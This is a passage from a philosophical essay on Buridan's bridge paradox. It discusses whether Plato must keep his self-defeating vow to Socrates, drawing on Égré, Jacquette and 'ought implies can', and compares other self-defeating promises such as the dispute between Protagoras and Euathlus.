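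The reply also does not help with versions that do not involve the future. Suppose a sign reads "The lamp is off", and someone swears that the lamp is on whenever the sign is true and off whenever it is false. If the lamp is off, the sign is true, so the lamp should be on. If the lamp is on, the sign is false, so the lamp should be off. There is no open choice to give the sign an intermediate value, and the natural conclusion is that nobody can keep such a promise.

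### If Socrates utters the Liar

Égré challenges Buridan by supposing that Socrates answers the vow with the Liar, "What I am saying is false". Plato cannot make this sentence true or false by throwing Socrates in or letting him cross. Buridan held that the Liar is simply false, so on his view Plato should throw Socrates in and will have kept his word. But a reader who doubts that the Liar can be false without also being true will think Socrates has said something that is true if and only if it is false, just as he seemed to at the original bridge. Rejecting the vow does not remove that difficulty. Égré concludes that the underlying problem is the existence of sentences that are neither true simpliciter nor false simpliciter, rather than the vow.

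He is right that rejecting the vow cannot deal with this reply, because the Liar leads to a contradiction before Plato has promised anything. Jacquette's approach does better here than it did with the original sentence, since no later event makes the Liar plainly true or plainly false. But the variant is weak evidence about the bridge because, unlike the Liar, "You will throw me in the water" is just a prediction when there is no vow. Buridan can reasonably explain the two sentences differently, although Bradwardine has the advantage of needing only one explanation.

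## What Plato owes Socrates: promises that defeat themselves

Whatever we decide about the bridge sentence, Plato still has to do something with Socrates. Buridan held that Plato does not have to keep his promise, and that he should not have made it without an exception. In Klima's translation, which Égré quotes with slight changes, the exception is for the case where Socrates utters "a proposition that has reference to the promise" and it follows that what Plato promised "cannot be made true".

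### Buridan's exception

A reply therefore falls under the exception only if it refers to the promise and thereby makes the promise impossible to fulfil. The bridge sentence makes the vow impossible to fulfil, but it less clearly refers to the promise, since Socrates mentions only Plato, himself and the water. Buridan must mean "reference" loosely, so that a statement refers to the promise if it is about the acts Plato promised. "You will let me cross" also refers to the promise in this sense, but Plato can keep his word when Socrates says it, so the exception does not apply. Nor does it apply to "A man is an animal", which has nothing to do with the promise.

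The exception must concern only the two original promises, though. If "what Plato promised" means the whole amended vow, exception included, Socrates' usual reply leads to a contradiction. If the exception applies, Plato has promised nothing about this reply, so there is nothing he cannot fulfil, and the exception does not apply. If it does not apply, Plato cannot fulfil the vow, so it does apply. When the exception concerns only the original promises, the bridge sentence falls under it, and Plato can do as he likes without breaking the amended vow.

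Even then, Socrates could answer, "Either your exception applies and you will let me cross, or it doesn't apply and you will throw me in." If the exception applies, this amounts to "You will let me cross." Plato can keep his vow in response to that, so the exception does not apply. If it does not apply, the answer amounts to the bridge sentence, "You will throw me in", so the exception does apply. Plato would be safer with a broader exception for any remark about his own future conduct, his vow or its exceptions, although this would also exclude some harmless replies. He would need to exclude the Liar separately, because it mentions none of these things.

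Read drew a similar lesson from Cervantes, that whoever made the gallows law should have worded it more carefully. But Plato has already sworn without exception, so Buridan also needs a reason why that vow does not bind Plato.

### Truth and fulfilment

Buridan judged the vow false, but its falsity alone cannot release Plato from it. If Socrates had said that a man is an animal and Plato, still angry, had turned him away, the vow would have been false as a prediction. Plato still ought to have kept it, and Socrates could justly have complained. If falsity cancelled a promise, anyone could escape one by breaking it.

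Whether Plato will do what he swore is therefore a different question from whether he ought to. Égré reads "will" as a prediction and sets aside the sense in which it means "ought". He adds that a fuller account could use a separate term for fulfilment, and refers readers to Bonevac's *Paradoxes of Fulfillment* (1990).

Truth and fulfilment can also differ when nobody breaks a promise. If no one ever speaks falsely to Plato, his promise to throw a false speaker into the water is true as a material conditional. But it would be odd to say that he fulfilled it, since he never had to do anything.

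Jacquette (2003), in *Conditional Intent in the Strange Case of Murder by Logic*, imagines a prisoner who swears that if nobody else murders the hated warden, he will probably try to do it himself. But the prisoner is not violent, has no access to the warden and expects someone else to act first, so he probably will not try. The prisoner concludes, by an apparently valid argument, that someone else will murder the warden. Nobody can predict a murder this way. Jacquette blames the word "probably", because the oath and the later premise rest on different evidence. An attempt is probable given the prisoner's hatred, but improbable given his character and lack of opportunity.

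Jacquette does not discuss the bridge in this paper, but his account of oaths applies to it. He holds that a conditional oath can be true as a sincere statement of intent, and that its maker can later falsify it by choosing not to act. If the condition is met, the oath requires him at most to try. If Plato was sincere when he swore, as he may well have been, his vow was true as a statement of intent but false as a forecast, and Socrates cannot accuse him of lying. Once Socrates has replied, however, Plato can no longer intend to keep both promises if he follows the argument, because he knows that he can't.

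Jacquette also remarks that prudent people promise only to try. If Plato had sworn only to try to let a true speaker cross and to try to throw a false speaker in, he could have kept his word by honestly trying to throw Socrates in and failing. Socrates would then have spoken falsely, and Plato would have tried to throw him in, as promised. But Plato could not have planned to fail, because an attempt he meant to fail would not be honest.

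### Ought implies can

A better reason for releasing Plato is that he cannot fulfil the vow. Ulatowski noticed that Buridan's answer is the contrapositive of "ought implies can", a principle associated with Kant. If Plato ought to keep the vow, he can keep it. He cannot, so he is not obliged to.

People usually object to this principle by pointing to those who have made themselves unable to do what they should. A tenant who gambles away his rent cannot pay it, they argue, but he still owes it. Plato is also partly to blame for being unable to keep his vow. But the tenant may find the money next month, whereas Plato can never keep both promises after Socrates's reply. If Plato still owes something, it must be something other than keeping the vow.

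The principle leaves a harder problem, because Plato can keep either promise singly. To show that he does not have to keep both, we need a further principle, which philosophers call agglomeration: someone who ought to do one thing and ought to do another ought to do both. Let A stand for "Plato keeps the promise to let a true speaker cross", B for "Plato keeps the promise to throw in a false speaker", and O for "it ought to be that". The argument is then:

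1. If O(A) and O(B), then O(A ∧ B). This is agglomeration.
2. If O(A ∧ B), then Plato can bring about both A and B.
3. Plato cannot bring about both A and B.
4. Therefore O(A) and O(B) are not both true.

This conclusion releases Plato from at least one promise, but does not establish which one, or whether he is free of both. Someone can also reject agglomeration, as Bernard Williams did in "Ethical Consistency". Plato may then have both obligations, even though he is certain to fail in one.

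According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we owe a promissory obligation only to the person we made the promise to, and that person can ordinarily release us from it. Socrates wants Plato bound by the promise to let a true speaker cross, but he would gladly release him from the promise to throw in a false speaker, which is really a threat. If he does, only the first promise remains, and Plato can keep it by not throwing Socrates into the water.

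Plato can still send Socrates home instead of letting him cross. If Plato does not throw him in, Socrates has spoken falsely, so the promise to let true speakers cross gives him no right to the bridge. Someone who thinks that Plato also owes it to God to keep his oath may doubt that Socrates can release him from it, and then the conflict remains.

Plato may also owe Socrates something for swearing so carelessly. Liberman (2020) reports wide agreement that promises create *pro tanto* obligations, which carry weight but can give way to more important ones. If I miss lunch with a friend to take a stranger to hospital, I have acted rightly but still owe my friend an explanation. Philosophers call this a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that arises when someone fails to do what he ought. Roderick Chisholm discussed a logical puzzle about such duties in 1963, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's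 *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* presents it using the example of a promise.

If Plato throws Socrates in, Socrates has spoken truly and deserves an apology for not being allowed to cross. If Plato doesn't throw him in, Plato has broken his promise to throw in a false speaker, but nobody would expect him to apologise to Socrates for that, which is another sign that he didn't owe it to Socrates to throw him in. Plato might still apologise for answering a plea with a rash oath, and reconsider the plea.

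### What to do with Socrates

Ulatowski thought that the vow and the bridge sentence were both indeterminate, and he advised Plato to err on the side of caution and let Socrates cross. He also joked that Plato and Socrates should throw Buridan off the bridge together.

Caution makes sense when we do not know which of two acts will turn out to be wrong, but Plato already knows that he will break one promise or the other, whatever he does. The better argument for Ulatowski's advice is that throwing a man in the water does him more harm than leaving him dry. This gives Plato a reason not to throw Socrates in, but it doesn't show that he should let Socrates cross, since he can send him home instead.

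Sancho's mercy rests on a similar comparison of harms, with a man's life at stake. The balanced arguments in the paradox leave the decision open, and Égré points out that Sancho's reasons for mercy come from outside it. If the man were a murderer on his way to kill innocent people, Sancho could hang him for the same kind of reason.

Even if neither act violates the vow, as Jacquette argued in 1991, it does not follow that Plato may throw Socrates in. People ordinarily should not throw others into rivers, and if the vow does not cover the case, Plato cannot use it as an excuse. He would then be free to refuse Socrates permission to cross, as he was before the vow.

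The plea bargain in *Probation or Jail* makes this easier to see. A prosecutor offers a suspect six weeks' probation if he tells the truth and two months in jail if he lies. The suspect replies that he will go to jail. If the bargain fails, the prosecutor has to go to trial rather than choose his sentence herself, and the suspect had expected to win at trial anyway.

### Other promises that defeat themselves

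At the bridge, both Plato's wording and Socrates's reply are at fault. Plato left out an exception he needed, but he could have kept his vow if Socrates had said almost anything else. It would be harsh to call the reply wrongful, since Plato let Socrates choose his words. Still, Socrates made the vow impossible to keep, so he has little ground to complain that Plato did not keep it.

Some promises fail without the other party doing anything. In his *Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle considers a man who swears that he will break his oath and then breaks it. Aristotle answers that the man has kept this particular oath without being a keeper of oaths in general. This answer works if the man swore to break a different oath. For example, if he swore to stay at home, later swore to break that oath, and then went out, he kept the later oath by breaking the earlier one. But if he swears to break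 the same oath he is swearing, he keeps it if and only if he breaks it. Kilvington discussed Aristotle's passage alongside the Liar.

"I promise not to keep this promise" has the same defect. The legal equivalent is "Do not obey this law", which Suber calls the "imperative liar" in *Other Selected Paradoxes and Reflexivities in Law*. In all these cases the fault is entirely in the wording. Saying that the speaker broke the promise doesn't help, because breaking it is what he promised to do. It is better to deny that he promised anything, since he has given his listener nothing to expect. Plato's vow is different, because until Socrates replied, both men knew what it required.

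Sometimes the act of making a promise breaks it. Anyone can go a day without making a promise, but a person who promises "I will make no promises today" has already failed. The fault again lies with the speaker, who could have kept to the plan by not promising it. *Pragmatic Reflexivity In Self-defeating And Self-justifying Expressions* (2006) makes the same point about statements, which can be free of contradiction and still be false whenever anyone asserts them.

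A person can also make a sound promise paradoxical by what they say later. In Oxford University Press' *Paradoxes and promises*, a roommate promises on Tuesday to say only true things on Wednesday. She does so until bedtime, when she says, "I didn't keep my promise." If this is true, everything she said that day was true, so she kept her promise and the remark is false. If it is false, she said something untrue, so she broke her promise and the remark is true.

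The roommate's promise is harmlessly worded, and she could have kept it by going to sleep. The fault lies in her later remark. Her case is still worse than the bridge in one respect, because the contradiction at the bridge disappears once we accept that Plato breaks his vow. If we say that the roommate broke her promise, her remark becomes true, so she kept the promise after all. Since her earlier statements were all true, whether she kept the promise depends only on a remark that denies she kept it, which makes that remark, in effect, the Liar sentence.

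Two promises by different people can also interfere with each other. Suber describes insurance policies that each exclude any loss covered by another policy. If someone holds two such policies, each insurer can point to the other and refuse to pay, but if neither policy applies, both exclusions fail. There are two stable answers, because either insurer can pay while the other relies on its exclusion, although Suber calls the case an endless oscillation. As with the Truth-teller, nothing decides between the two answers. Either policy would work on its own, so the fault lies in how their wordings combine.

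The most famous dispute of this kind is between Protagoras, a Greek sophist of the fifth century BC, and his pupil Euathlus. In Suber's account, Euathlus promised to pay for his lessons in argument once he had won his first case. He then took no cases, and Protagoras sued him. Protagoras argued that if he won the suit, Euathlus would have to pay by order of the court, and if he lost, Euathlus would have to pay under the contract because he would have won his first case. Euathlus replied that if he won, the court would have released him from paying, and if he lost, he would owe nothing because he would not yet have won a case.

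Considering the order of events removes most of the difficulty in this dispute, which Graham Priest mentions as an apparent case of a true contradiction. When Protagoras sues, Euathlus has never won a case and owes nothing, so the court should find for him. That verdict is his first win, so the fee falls due, and Protagoras can sue again and win. According to Suber, most commentators reach this result. The order of events does not help Plato, because his one act both settles whether Socrates spoke truly and breaks the promise that applies.

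The contract was badly worded because it did not specify whether a suit over the fee would count as the first case, and Protagoras exploited the gap by suing. As at the bridge, the fault lies in both the wording and the other party's response. A judge has remedies a logician lacks. Suber suggests the judge could rule that this case does not count, find that the two men never agreed on what "first case" meant, or order Euathlus to pay for the teaching time.

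The judges in the ancient stories avoid giving a verdict. In one version, the puzzled court adjourns for a hundred years. Suber observes that this amounts to a judgment for Euathlus, who can keep his money while everyone waits for him to take another case. The sceptic Sextus Empiricus tells the story of a different teacher, Korax, and an unnamed pupil. His judges decide that the two arguments are equally strong and throw both men out of court. Sancho also found the arguments equal, but he gave a verdict. If Plato followed the judges in Sextus, he would send Socrates away without letting him cross or throwing him in the water.
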